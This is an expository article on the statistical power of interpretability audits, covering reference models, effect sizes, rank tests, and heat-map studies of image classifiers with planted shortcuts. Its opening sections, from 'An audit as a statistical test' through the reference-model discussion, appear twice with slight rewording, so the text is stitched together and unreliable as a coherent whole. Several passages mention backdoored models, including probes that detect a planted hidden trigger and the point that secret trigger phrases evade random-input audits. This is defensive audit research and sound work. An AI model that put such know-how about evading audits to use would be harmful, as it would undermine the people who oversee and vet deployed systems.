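# Statistical power of interpretability audits: how many reference models, inputs and internal units it takes to detect a flawed model

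## An audit as a statistical test

In an interpretability audit, an auditor examines a trained AI model's inner workings as well as its answers. The auditor applies an interpretability method, a technique for describing what happens inside a neural network, and checks whether the description reveals a defect. These descriptions also vary for reasons unrelated to defects. Training the same network twice produces two models with different internals, and the description of a single model changes with the inputs the auditor runs. An auditor who finds something odd therefore needs to know how often something equally odd appears in models without defects. Hypothesis tests are designed for this kind of question, and they provide a way to calculate how many reference models, inputs and internal units an audit needs.

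Suppose a bank plans to let a language model read loan applications and recommend decisions, and an auditor suspects that this model, the target model, gives weight to the applicant's name. The auditor also has five reference models, which the developer trained the same way as the target but on data free of the suspected bias. The auditor runs 200 loan applications, the audit inputs, through each model. Each model has about 16,000 units, which are internal components that the auditor can test one at a time. These numbers are invented, but their proportions are realistic. Models have many units and inputs are easy to get, but reference models are scarce because each one requires its own training run.

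An explanation is whatever an interpretability method produces, and the auditor can choose among several kinds. A heat map marks the parts of an input that most influence the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how software can draw one for an image classifier by tracing gradients from the output back to the input, which estimates how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. A linear probe is a simple classifier that the auditor trains on the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) to predict some property, such as the applicant's nationality. An SAE feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many thousands, ideally each with one recognisable meaning. A circuit is a graph of the internal components that jointly produce a behaviour, for instance the route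 from the name to the word "decline". The bank's audit will use the simplest score available, the share of the heat map's weight that falls on the name, averaged over the 200 applications.

### Two questions an auditor can ask

An auditor can ask whether a model contains a certain property, or whether it differs from sound models of its kind. The first question concerns one model and can be answered with inputs alone. The auditor trains a probe on the activations from some applications and tests it on others to learn whether nationality is readable from the model's internals. The second question also requires reference models. The bank mostly needs an answer to the second question, because any competent language model has learned which names are common in which countries, and a probe will probably find nationality in the sound models too.

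Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) give a real example of the difference in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They graphed which SAE features at one layer of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, are active together with which features at a later layer. In the base model, which had undergone no reinforcement learning (training by reward), 1% of the active features at the later layer received 42.7% of the graph's weight, far more than in a shuffled graph. A researcher who looked only at a version trained by reinforcement learning would have found the same concentration and could easily have attributed it to that training.

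### False alarms, power and AUROC

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, frame an AI audit as a hypothesis test. They write the requirement as a function g of the model f, and call the model compliant if g(f) ≤ 0. The null hypothesis is that the model complies, and the auditor presumes this until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. For the bank, the null hypothesis is that the target model gives the name no more weight than sound models do, and it includes the spread of scores expected if that is true. A regulator can swap the hypotheses and presume non-compliance, which moves the burden of proof to the company.

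Cen and Alur's example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not name the null hypothesis. If the tool is presumed fair, an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible, because a small sample is unlikely to overturn that presumption. Under the same presumption, no amount of data can make a finding of fairness "significant", because a test can reject its null hypothesis but cannot confirm it. Cen and Alur wrote mainly about audits that use only inputs and outputs, but the same logic applies to a score taken from inside the model.

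Two probabilities describe any such test. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the auditor flags a sound model, and by convention auditors often set it at 5%. Power is the chance that the auditor flags a model with a defect of a stated size. A test with excellent power against a gross defect may have almost none against a subtle one. Effect size is the size of the defect divided by the ordinary spread of results among sound models. If sound models differ from each other by about one percentage point and the defect adds two, the effect size is 2. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), a paper on testing privacy guarantees, describes power, sample size and effect size as a triad in which any two determine the third, and gives 80% as a typical target for power. An audit that flags nothing is evidence of a sound model only to the extent that the audit had power. To measure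 power directly, researchers need models that they know to be flawed, and they usually get them by planting defects.

Many studies report neither rate and give an AUROC instead. This is the chance that a detector gives a random defective case a higher score than a random sound case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It does not require choosing a threshold, but its meaning depends on what the cases are. Barez and colleagues mention linear probes that predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether a hidden trigger in a language model was active. The cases in that experiment were inputs, and the researchers had planted the trigger themselves. The result does not show how often the same method would raise an alarm on a model that had no trigger.

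### Two sources of spread

The bank's target has an average score, and that score is uncertain for two reasons. Sound models trained separately differ from each other, which is the between-model spread. And 200 applications are only a sample, so a different 200 would give the same model a somewhat different average, which is the within-model noise. If the two are independent, their variances add:

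$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{n}$$

Here n is the number of audit inputs. It divides only the second term.

An audit of one model therefore cannot reliably detect defects below a certain size. If scores are normally distributed and the auditor has enough reference models to know the mean and standard deviation for sound models, flagging only scores more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean keeps false alarms at 5%. Defective models vary as well, so their mean must be another 0.842 standard deviations higher for 80% of them to exceed that threshold. In total, the defect must shift the score by 1.645 + 0.842 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations. Using more inputs reduces the standard deviation, but not below σ_between, so the smallest shift the audit can detect at these rates is about 2.5 σ_between.

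Suppose sound models differ by 1 percentage point in the weight they put on names, and individual applications within one model differ by 10 points. The smallest shift the auditor can detect then falls as follows (own calculation).

| Audit inputs per model | Standard deviation of the score | Shift detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.24 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 1.41 points | 3.5 points |
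| 400 | 1.12 points | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.00 points | 2.5 points |

The first few hundred inputs are well worth running, but the next 9,600 lower the detectable shift by only 0.3 points. A defect at the floor is large by other measures, since it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96 between sound and defective models (own calculation).

Neuropsychologists have long faced this limit, because they often compare one patient with brain damage to a small group of healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar* that such tests have low power because they depend on the standard deviation of the healthy population rather than on the standard error used in most tests, which shrinks as the sample grows. A patient two standard deviations below the mean of 16 controls has a 58% chance of being detected. In their software, each control after the fifteenth adds less than half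 a percentage point to that chance. With infinitely many controls, it would be 64% (own calculation).

How much the floor matters depends on which source of spread is larger, which varies by measurement. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports 25 training runs of an image generator that differed only in the random noise drawn during training. The standard deviation of a common image-quality score was 0.336 between runs and 0.144 between repeated samples from one run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that variation between training runs of a language model was about twice the sampling error of 3.4 percentage points implied by a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

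*Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) is one counter-example. It sorted problems by how hard they were for a model, and the sorting differed between separately trained models. Yet two evaluations of one fixed model, with 32 samples each, differed 81% as much as evaluations of two separately trained models did. At 128 samples the share was still 74%, so adding inputs was the right choice there. None of these three studies measured explanations, so their ratios do not transfer to heat maps or probes. They do show that an auditor has to measure both components before deciding what to add.

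For explanations, the between-model part is not zero. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term decision-basis multiplicity for models that perform equally well and give the same answer to the same input while relying on different parts of it. The paper tests for this by comparing the most relevant features in two models' heat maps, but cautions that a difference in heat maps is not conclusive evidence of a difference in mechanism. SAE features are also hard to match between models. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that sparse autoencoders trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features, so a unit in one model may have no counterpart in another.

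An auditor can separately reduce the different parts of within-model noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits this noise into variation between questions and variation between repeated answers to one question. Asking each question several times reduces only the second. The explanation method may also add randomness. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that SHAP, a popular way of scoring input features, can return different scores for the same model and input when its random seed changes. Running the same applications through every model helps too, because an application that draws attention to the name in all of them shifts all the scores together and doesn't affect the comparison.

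### How many reference models

The 2.5 floor assumed that the auditor knew the spread of sound models exactly. The bank's auditor has five of them. Say their scores are 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6%, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target scores 7%. Two standard deviations above the mean looks suspicious, and a normal distribution would put the chance of so high a score at 2.3%. But five models give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The correction that Rittmo and McIntosh describe is a modified t-test,

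$$t_{B-1} = \frac{y - \bar{y}}{s\sqrt{(B+1)/B}}$$

where y is the target's score, ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the references, and B is their number. It gives t = 1.83 on four degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.07, so the auditor does not flag the model. The target would have needed about 7.3%. Against a defect that shifts the score by 2.5 true standard deviations, five references give a power of about 59%, where unlimited references would give 80% (own calculation).

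The t-test relies on the normal distribution, and nobody can check that from five numbers. A rank test does without it. If the target is sound, and the same process produced it and the references, then each position in the ranking is equally likely. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of references at least as extreme as the target}}{B + 1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the target itself. *Exact testing with random permutations* derives the same expression for tests that randomly reshuffle data, and *How do my distributions differ?* notes that the added 1 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level. With five references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the target puts its entire weight on the name. An auditor needs 19 references to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. With 19, the target must exceed all of them to reach 0.05, and a target with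 a defect of 2.5 standard deviations does so about 72% of the time (own calculation).

Chen and colleagues show how severe this is in practice. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B four times, changing only the random seed, and measured the share of graph edges on which any two versions disagreed. That share was 0.034 to 0.038 between two reruns and about 0.06 between the base model and a fine-tuned version, which is 17.8 standard deviations above the average between reruns. Yet a rank test with four reruns cannot give a p-value below 1/5. The team later trained 20 reruns and found that the base model was further from every one than any two reruns were from each other, which lowered the p-value to 1/21. This still assumes that the base model would behave like one more rerun if fine-tuning had no effect. Chen and colleagues call that assumption a modelling choice, because all the reruns started from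 the base model.

They also found that rebuilding a graph on a different type of graphics processor changed it about as much as two reruns differ from each other, and they withdrew an earlier conclusion because of this. An auditor who scores the target on one machine and takes the reference scores from another could mistake a hardware difference for a defect in the target.

One way around the floor is to test several targets. In the same study, four models were fine-tuned on examples and four on preferences, and the two groups' distances from the base model did not overlap. If the two recipes were equivalent, the chance of such a clean split would be at most 1 in 35. That p-value, from eight runs, is lower than any that 20 reruns of a single recipe can give against the base.

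## An audit as a statistical test

In an interpretability audit, an auditor inspects a trained AI model's inner workings as well as its answers. The auditor applies an interpretability method, a technique for describing what happens inside a neural network, and checks whether the description reveals a defect. These descriptions also vary for reasons unrelated to defects. Training the same network twice produces two models with different internals, and the description of a single model depends on which inputs the auditor runs. An auditor who finds something odd therefore needs to know how often something equally odd appears in models without defects. Statisticians answer such questions with hypothesis tests, which also provide a way to calculate how many models, inputs and internal units an audit needs.

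Suppose a bank plans to let a language model read loan applications and recommend decisions, and an auditor suspects that this model, the target model, gives weight to the applicant's name. The auditor also has five reference models, which the developer trained by the same recipe on data free of the suspected bias. The auditor runs 200 loan applications, the audit inputs, through each model. Each model has about 16,000 units, which are internal components that the auditor can test one at a time. These numbers are imaginary, but their proportions are realistic. Units are plentiful and inputs are easy to get, but reference models are scarce because each one requires a training run.

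An explanation is whatever an interpretability method produces, and the auditor can choose among several kinds. A heat map marks the parts of an input that most influence the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how software can draw one for an image classifier by tracing gradients from the output back to the input, which estimates how sensitive the prediction is to each pixel. A linear probe is a simple classifier that the auditor trains on the model's activations (the numbers its layers compute) to predict some property, such as the applicant's nationality. An SAE feature comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many thousands, each ideally with one recognisable meaning. A circuit is a graph of the internal components that jointly produce a behaviour, for instance the route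 from the name to the word "decline". In the bank's case the score will be the simplest one available, the share of the heat map's weight that falls on the name, averaged over the 200 applications.

### Two questions an auditor can ask

An auditor needs only inputs to test whether a single model contains some property. The auditor trains a probe on the model's activations from some applications and tests it on others to learn whether nationality is readable from the model's internals. To test whether the model differs from sound models of its kind, the auditor also needs reference models. The bank mostly needs this second test, because any competent language model has learned which names are common in which countries, so a probe will probably find nationality in the sound models too.

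*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) gives a real example of the difference. The researchers took Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, and drew a graph of which SAE features at one layer are active together with which features at a later layer. In the base model, which had undergone no reinforcement learning (training by reward), 1% of the active features at the later layer received 42.7% of the graph's weight, far more than in a shuffled graph. A researcher who looked only at a version trained by reinforcement learning would have found the same concentration and could easily have attributed it to that training.

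### False alarms, power and AUROC

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an AI audit as a hypothesis test. It writes the requirement as a function g of the model f, and the model complies if g(f) ≤ 0. The null hypothesis is that the model complies, and the auditor presumes this until the evidence is strong enough to reject it. For the bank, the null hypothesis is that the target gives the name no more weight than sound models do, and it includes the spread of scores expected if that is true. A regulator can instead make non-compliance the null hypothesis, which moves the burden of proof to the company.

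Cen and Alur give the example of New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's rules call for enough historical data to make the audit "statistically significant" but don't specify the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that the tool is fair, an employer does best by handing over as little data as possible, because a test on little data is unlikely to reject that hypothesis. No amount of data would make a finding of fairness "significant" either, because a test can reject its null hypothesis but can't confirm it. Cen and Alur wrote mainly about audits that use only a model's inputs and outputs, but the same logic applies to a score taken from inside the model.

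Two probabilities describe any such test. The false-alarm rate is the chance that the auditor flags a sound model, and auditors often set it at 5% by convention. Power is the chance that the auditor flags a model with a defect of a stated size. The size matters because a test with high power against a large defect may have almost none against a subtle one. Effect size compares the defect's effect on the results with the ordinary spread among sound models. If sound models differ from each other by about one percentage point and the defect adds two, the effect size is 2. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026), a paper on testing privacy guarantees, describes power, sample size and effect size as a triad in which any two determine the third, and gives 80% as an example of a high target for power. An audit that flags nothing is informative only to the extent that it had power.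 To measure power directly, researchers need models that they know to be flawed, which they can make by planting defects.

Many studies instead report an AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random defective case a higher score than a random sound case. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calculating it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but its meaning depends on what counts as a case. Barez and colleagues mention linear probes that predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, whether a hidden trigger in a language model was active. The cases were inputs, and researchers had planted the trigger themselves. A near-perfect AUROC over inputs doesn't show how often the same method would raise an alarm on a model with no trigger.

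### Two sources of spread

The bank's target has an average score, and that score is uncertain for two reasons. Sound models trained separately differ from each other, which is the between-model spread. And 200 applications are only a sample, so a different 200 would give the same model a somewhat different average, which is the within-model noise. If the two are independent, their variances add:

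$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{within}}^2}{n}$$

Here n is the number of audit inputs. It divides only the second term.

Even when the auditor has enough reference models to know the mean and standard deviation of sound models' scores, an audit of one model can reliably detect only defects above a certain size. If scores follow a normal distribution, the auditor keeps false alarms at 5% by flagging only scores more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. Defective models' scores vary too, so for 80% of them to exceed that threshold, their mean must be 0.842 standard deviations above it. The defect must therefore shift the mean score by 1.645 + 0.842 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations. Using more inputs reduces the standard deviation, but not below the between-model spread.

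Suppose sound models differ by 1 percentage point in the weight they put on names, and individual applications within one model differ by 10 points. The shift the auditor can detect then falls as follows (own calculation).

| Audit inputs per model | Standard deviation of the score | Shift detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.24 points | 5.6 points |
| 100 | 1.41 points | 3.5 points |
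| 400 | 1.12 points | 2.8 points |
| 10,000 | 1.00 points | 2.5 points |

The first few hundred inputs are well worth running, but the next 9,600 lower the detectable shift by only 0.3 points. A defect at the floor is large by other measures, since it corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96 between sound and defective models (own calculation).

Neuropsychologists work under the same limit because they often compare one patient with brain damage to a small group of healthy people. Rittmo and McIntosh explain in *The R package singcar* why such tests are weak. The power of these tests depends on the standard deviation of the healthy population, while the power of most tests depends on a standard error that shrinks as the sample grows. With 16 controls, a test has a 58% chance of detecting a patient two standard deviations below the mean. In the paper's worked example, each control after the fifteenth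 raises that chance by less than half a percentage point. With infinitely many controls, it would be 64% (own calculation).

How much the floor matters depends on which source of spread is larger, and that varies by measurement. *The FID Lottery* (2026) reports 25 training runs of an image generator that differed only in the random noise drawn during training. The standard deviation of a common image-quality score was 0.336 between runs and 0.144 between repeated samples from one run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for a language model. The sampling error implied by a 1,000-item benchmark was 3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was about twice as large.

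However, more inputs were the better choice in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), which sorted problems by how hard a model found them. Separately trained models disagreed about the sorting, but two evaluations of one fixed model, with 32 samples each, disagreed 81% as much as two separately trained models did. With 128 samples, the share was still 74%. None of these three studies measured explanations, so their ratios do not transfer to heat maps or probes. An auditor has to measure both the disagreement between models and the disagreement between repeated evaluations of one model before deciding what to add.

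For explanations, there is reason to expect a sizeable between-model part. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term decision-basis multiplicity for models that perform about equally well and give the same answer to the same input while relying on different parts of it. Its test compares the most relevant features in two models' heat maps, but according to the paper, a difference in heat maps is not conclusive evidence of a difference in mechanism. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are a further problem because a feature in one autoencoder may have no counterpart in another. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features.

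Within-model noise has several sources, which an auditor can reduce separately. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits it into variation between questions and variation between repeated answers to the same question. Asking each question several times reduces only the latter. The explanation method may also add randomness. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that SHAP, a popular way of scoring input features, can return different scores for the same model and input when its random seed changes. Running the same applications through every model also helps, because an application that draws attention to the name in all of them shifts all the scores together and barely changes the comparison between models.

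### How many reference models

The floor of 2.5 assumed that the auditor knew the spread of sound models exactly. The bank's auditor has five of them. Say their scores are 4, 4, 5, 6 and 6%, with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the target scores 7%. Two standard deviations above the mean looks suspicious, and a normal distribution would put the chance of so high a score at 2.3%. But five models give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. The correction that Rittmo and McIntosh describe is a modified t-test,

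$$t_{B-1} = \frac{y - \bar{y}}{s\sqrt{(B+1)/B}}$$

where y is the target's score, ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the references, and B is their number. It gives t = 1.83 on four degrees of freedom and a p-value of 0.07, so the auditor does not flag the model. The target would have needed about 7.3%. Against a defect that shifts the score by 2.5 true standard deviations, five references give a power of about 59%, where unlimited references would give 80% (own calculation).

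The t-test relies on the normal distribution, and nobody can check that from five numbers. A rank test does without it. If the target is sound, and the same process produced it and the references, then each position in the ranking is equally likely. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of references at least as extreme as the target}}{B + 1}$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the target itself. *Exact testing with random permutations* derives the same expression for tests that reshuffle data at random, and *How do my distributions differ?* notes that the added 1 keeps the false-alarm rate at or below the chosen level. With five references, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or 0.17, even if the target puts its entire weight on the name. An auditor needs 19 references to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. With 19, the target reaches 0.05 only if it exceeds every reference, and a target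 with a defect of 2.5 standard deviations does so about 72% of the time (own calculation).

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B four times, changing only the random seed, and measured the share of graph edges that any two versions did not have in common. Two reruns differed by 0.034 to 0.038. The base model and a fine-tuned version differed by about 0.06, which is 17.8 standard deviations above the average distance between reruns. Even with a gap that large, a rank test with four reruns could not give a p-value below 1/5. The team later trained 20 reruns and reached p = 1/21, because the base model was further from every rerun than any two reruns were from each other. This result still depends on the assumption that the base model would look like another rerun if fine-tuning had no effect. Chen and colleagues call this assumption a modelling choice, because all the reruns started from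 the base model.

When they rebuilt a graph on a different type of graphics processor, it changed by about as much as it does between two reruns, so they withdrew an earlier conclusion. An auditor who scores the target on one machine and takes the reference scores from another could mistake a hardware difference for a defect in the model.

One way to get below the floor is to test several targets. In the same study, four models fine-tuned on examples and four fine-tuned on preferences had moved away from the base model by amounts that did not overlap. If the two recipes were equivalent, the chance of such a complete separation would be at most 1 in 35, so these eight runs gave a lower p-value than the 20 reruns had. In *Assessment of visually guided reaching in prodromal Alzheimer's disease*, Mitchell, McIntosh and colleagues (2020) planned a similar approach for patients. Knowing that individual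 tests had low power, they would compare each patient with about 24 healthy people and then test whether deficits were more frequent in the patient group than expected by chance. The bank's auditor could have the developer rerun the suspect recipe four times, but this would test only the recipe. If someone had tampered with the one model that the bank is about to use, the reruns would not contain the tampering.

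### Rare failures

A test on averages is poor at detecting a defect that appears only occasionally. If the target puts an extra 50 points of weight on the name in one application out of 100 and behaves normally in the rest, its average score rises by half a point. That is half a between-model standard deviation, and the test has a power of about 13% at best (own calculation). The auditor would do better to look for single failures, provided they can recognise one.

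If failures occur at a rate r, the chance of meeting at least one in n independent inputs is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 95% gives the rule n ≈ 3/r. Detecting a failure that occurs in one application out of 100 therefore takes about 300 inputs, and one in 1,000 takes about 3,000. With 200 applications, the auditor has an 87% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in 100 and an 18% chance of catching one that occurs once in 1,000. If none of the 200 fails, the auditor can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above 1.5%. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) uses the same formula to decide how many spot checks to run on AI-driven research. If a quarter of the checks would fail, 17 of them give a 99% chance of at least one failure.

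The formula assumes that the auditor draws inputs from the same population that the model will receive in use. Sampling this way can't reliably detect a secret trigger phrase, because someone who plants one will choose words that almost never occur in ordinary applications. This makes r so close to zero that no feasible n is large enough.

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose the auditor's test has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, and it flags the bank's model. The probability that the model is flawed also depends on how common flawed models are. If 1% of 10,000 models are flawed, the test catches 80 of those 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 sound models, which is 495, so 80 of the 575 flagged models, or about 14%, are flawed. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) applies the same arithmetic to a dementia screening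 test with these error rates.

If 10% of models were flawed, 64% of alarms would be correct, and if 50% were flawed, 94% would be. Nobody knows the true share for language models. An auditor with a specific reason for suspicion, such as a complaint from a rejected applicant, can assume a higher share than one who screens every model on the market. Lowering the false-alarm rate would also make alarms much more reliable. At a rate of 1%, with power unchanged, 45% of alarms would be correct even if only one model in 100 were flawed (own calculation). However, the rank test needs 99 reference models to reach a false-alarm rate of 1%.

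When an audit correctly flags a flawed model, it tends to overestimate the size of the flaw. Colquhoun simulated 100,000 experiments with a true effect of 1 standard deviation and a power of 78%, and the average estimated effect among the significant results was 1.14 standard deviations. This happens because experiments that overestimate the effect by chance are more likely to reach significance.

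These error rates all assume a single test, chosen in advance and run on fresh data. Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the basic statistical guarantees, and that even fresh data for each audit does not by itself control the errors across many audits. The problem gets worse when auditors use the results of earlier audits to decide whether to run another. The bank's auditor could violate these conditions without noticing by trying several kinds of heat map on the 200 applications, keeping the one that makes the target look worst, and then testing it on the same 200. Testing all 16,000 units at a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 800 false alarms on average, even if the model were sound.

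*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) offers a partial remedy for auditors who choose each step based on the last. It uses two null hypotheses, one about the model and one about the auditor. The first is that no group of inputs, within a stated class, scores below a threshold. The second is that the auditor's search eventually settles on groups that score below it. The two nulls cannot both be true, so testing each at 5% keeps the overall chance of a false rejection at 5%.

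## Image classifiers that rely on a shortcut

Image classifiers often learn shortcuts, also called spurious signals, which are features that predict the right label in the training images but have nothing to do with the task. One network for detecting hip fractures, for example, relied on the type of scanner that had taken the X-ray. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain that ordinary testing tends to miss shortcuts because the test images often contain them too. Researchers can easily plant a shortcut by adding a mark to the training images of one class.

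*Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tests whether explanations reveal planted shortcuts to someone who doesn't know what to look for. It describes an engineer who receives a finished network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag on the X-rays. This engineer has a harder task than the bank's auditor, who already suspects that the model uses the applicant's name.

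### How the experiment worked

The team used three tasks: estimating a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray ("bone age"), grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten dog breeds. For each defective model, they added one of three signals (a text tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of a single class. In the bone-age task, the marked class was pre-puberty.

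To check that a model relied on the signal, they took images without it that the model assigned to other classes, added the signal, and measured the share that the model then moved to the marked class. They called a model spurious if this share was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The gap between the thresholds leaves little doubt about which models are defective, but it limited the experiment to severe defects. The results can't show how well an audit would detect a model that follows the signal in, say, 30% of cases.

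The team drew heat maps with four methods: plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, and integrated gradients adds them up as the image fades in from black. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient calculation so that only positive contributions pass back through the network. The team compared heat maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which scores how alike two images look and equals 1 if they are identical.

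They defined three measures. The known spurious signal detection measure (K-SSD) is high if a spurious model's heat map marks the signal and nothing else. The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the heat maps of spurious and normal models on images without the signal, which may be the only images an unsuspecting auditor has. A high CCM means the spurious model's heat maps look like a normal model's. The false alarm measure (FAM) makes the same comparison on images with the signal. A high FAM means an auditor could mistake a normal model for a spurious one. The scores for bone age were as follows.

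| Measure | Heat maps compared | Tag, plain gradients | Tag, guided backpropagation | Blur, plain gradients | Blur, guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SSD | Spurious model with signal; ideal map of the signal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| CCM | Spurious and normal models, no signal | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| FAM | Spurious and normal models, with signal | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

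Adebayo and colleagues concluded that heat maps can confirm a visible shortcut if the auditor already suspects it and has images that contain it. They found heat maps ineffective for detecting the blur or any signal the auditor doesn't know about. They also warned that heat maps can make a sound model look flawed.

### The missing comparison between normal models

A K-SSD of 0.65 is informative only if normal models score lower. The study makes this comparison with FAM-GT, which measures how closely a normal model's heat map matches the ideal map of the signal. For the tag in the bone-age task, plain gradients scored 0.56 on normal models, so reliance on the tag raised the score by only 0.09. In the dog task, normal models scored 0.76 and spurious models 0.71. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted in a dog classifier's gradients would therefore have had no reason to think the classifier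 relied on it.

The CCM doesn't show whether the heat maps could have alerted an auditor, because the paper doesn't report how similar the heat maps of two normal models are. Adebayo and colleagues read SSIM values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. On that scale, the score of 0.37 means that the heat maps of spurious and normal models looked quite different. But normal models also differ from each other. The spurious model would stand out if two normal models typically scored 0.60 with each other, but not if they typically scored 0.37.

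Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, measured this kind of similarity for a different task. They trained two ordinary ResNet-50 networks on separate halves of a large photo collection and compared their heat maps on the same test images. The average SSIM was 0.163 for plain gradients and 0.270 for integrated gradients. The heat maps of two sound models can therefore be less alike than those of the spurious and normal bone-age models. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because X-rays and photographs have different backgrounds and the two photo networks learned from different images, but they do show that a low SSIM alone isn't a sign of a defect.

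A high SSIM can be just as misleading. The two sound networks' maps had an SSIM of 0.872 under Grad-CAM, a method that highlights large regions of an image. But when Ye and Farnia compared the 500 most important pixels in each map, the overlap was only 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute the high SSIM to Grad-CAM's concentrated, blocky patterns.

Other studies of heat maps differ widely in how much spread they report between models. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) compared ten networks per architecture, trained from different seeds to judge whether images look authentic. Heat maps from LIME, a method that perturbs parts of the image, had an average correlation of about 0.85. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* examined glaucoma classifiers trained on five different portions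 of the data, and the median correlations for two architectures were generally between 0 and 0.25. *The Explainability Illusion* (2026) describes a vision model trained three times on the same data distribution. The three seeds produced three kinds of heat map, which the paper calls aligned, inverted and unexplainable.

### Five models and an unknown number of images

According to the appendix, Adebayo and colleagues trained five models per category from different seeds and averaged the scores. The paper doesn't report how many images each mean covers, or whether its standard errors measure variation between models or between images. This matters for values such as the CCM of 0.37, which has a standard error of 0.0031.

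If that standard error was calculated across images, it measures only within-model noise. If the CCM varied between models with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the mean for five models would be about 0.022, or seven times the published figure (own calculation). If the published standard error was instead calculated across the five models, their CCMs were very consistent, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. Even then, the score for pairs of normal models would be needed to judge whether 0.37 is unusual.

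The team could have calculated that score without training new models, since five normal models form ten pairs. Those pairs would not be independent, because each model appears in four of them. But if the team had given each model a single score, five models per group would have been enough to detect a difference of about two between-model standard deviations with 80% power. If the two groups' scores had not overlapped, a one-sided rank test would have given p = 1/252, or 0.004 (own calculations).

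Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept-based explanations with TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. For bone age, the concepts were six regions of the hand and wrist. On images without the signal, the concept rankings of spurious and normal models did not differ significantly in a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of values come from the same distribution. The team took this as a sign of high similarity, but a test with little power would give the same result. If the test compared six scores from one model with six from another, it could reach significance only if the two sets were almost completely separate (own calculation). The team fitted each concept 100 times, but repeated fits to one model reduce only within-model noise.

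Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, built the missing comparison into their score. They trained 12 reference models of the ResNet-50 type, identical except for the random seed, and drew heat maps for 50 ordinary test images. A target's anomaly score is its average distance from the references divided by the average distance between references:

$$A = \frac{\text{mean distance from target to references}}{\text{mean distance between two references}}$$

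The researchers counted a target as detected if its average score over the images exceeded that of every reference. Four of their 24 defective models had learned a shortcut, because they had printed the number of the correct class in the corner of 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the training images. Integrated gradients detected all four, guided backpropagation two, and Grad-CAM one. These heat maps contained evidence of the shortcut even though the test images did not have the number printed on them. This weakens the general claim that heat maps are useless when the auditor doesn't know the signal.

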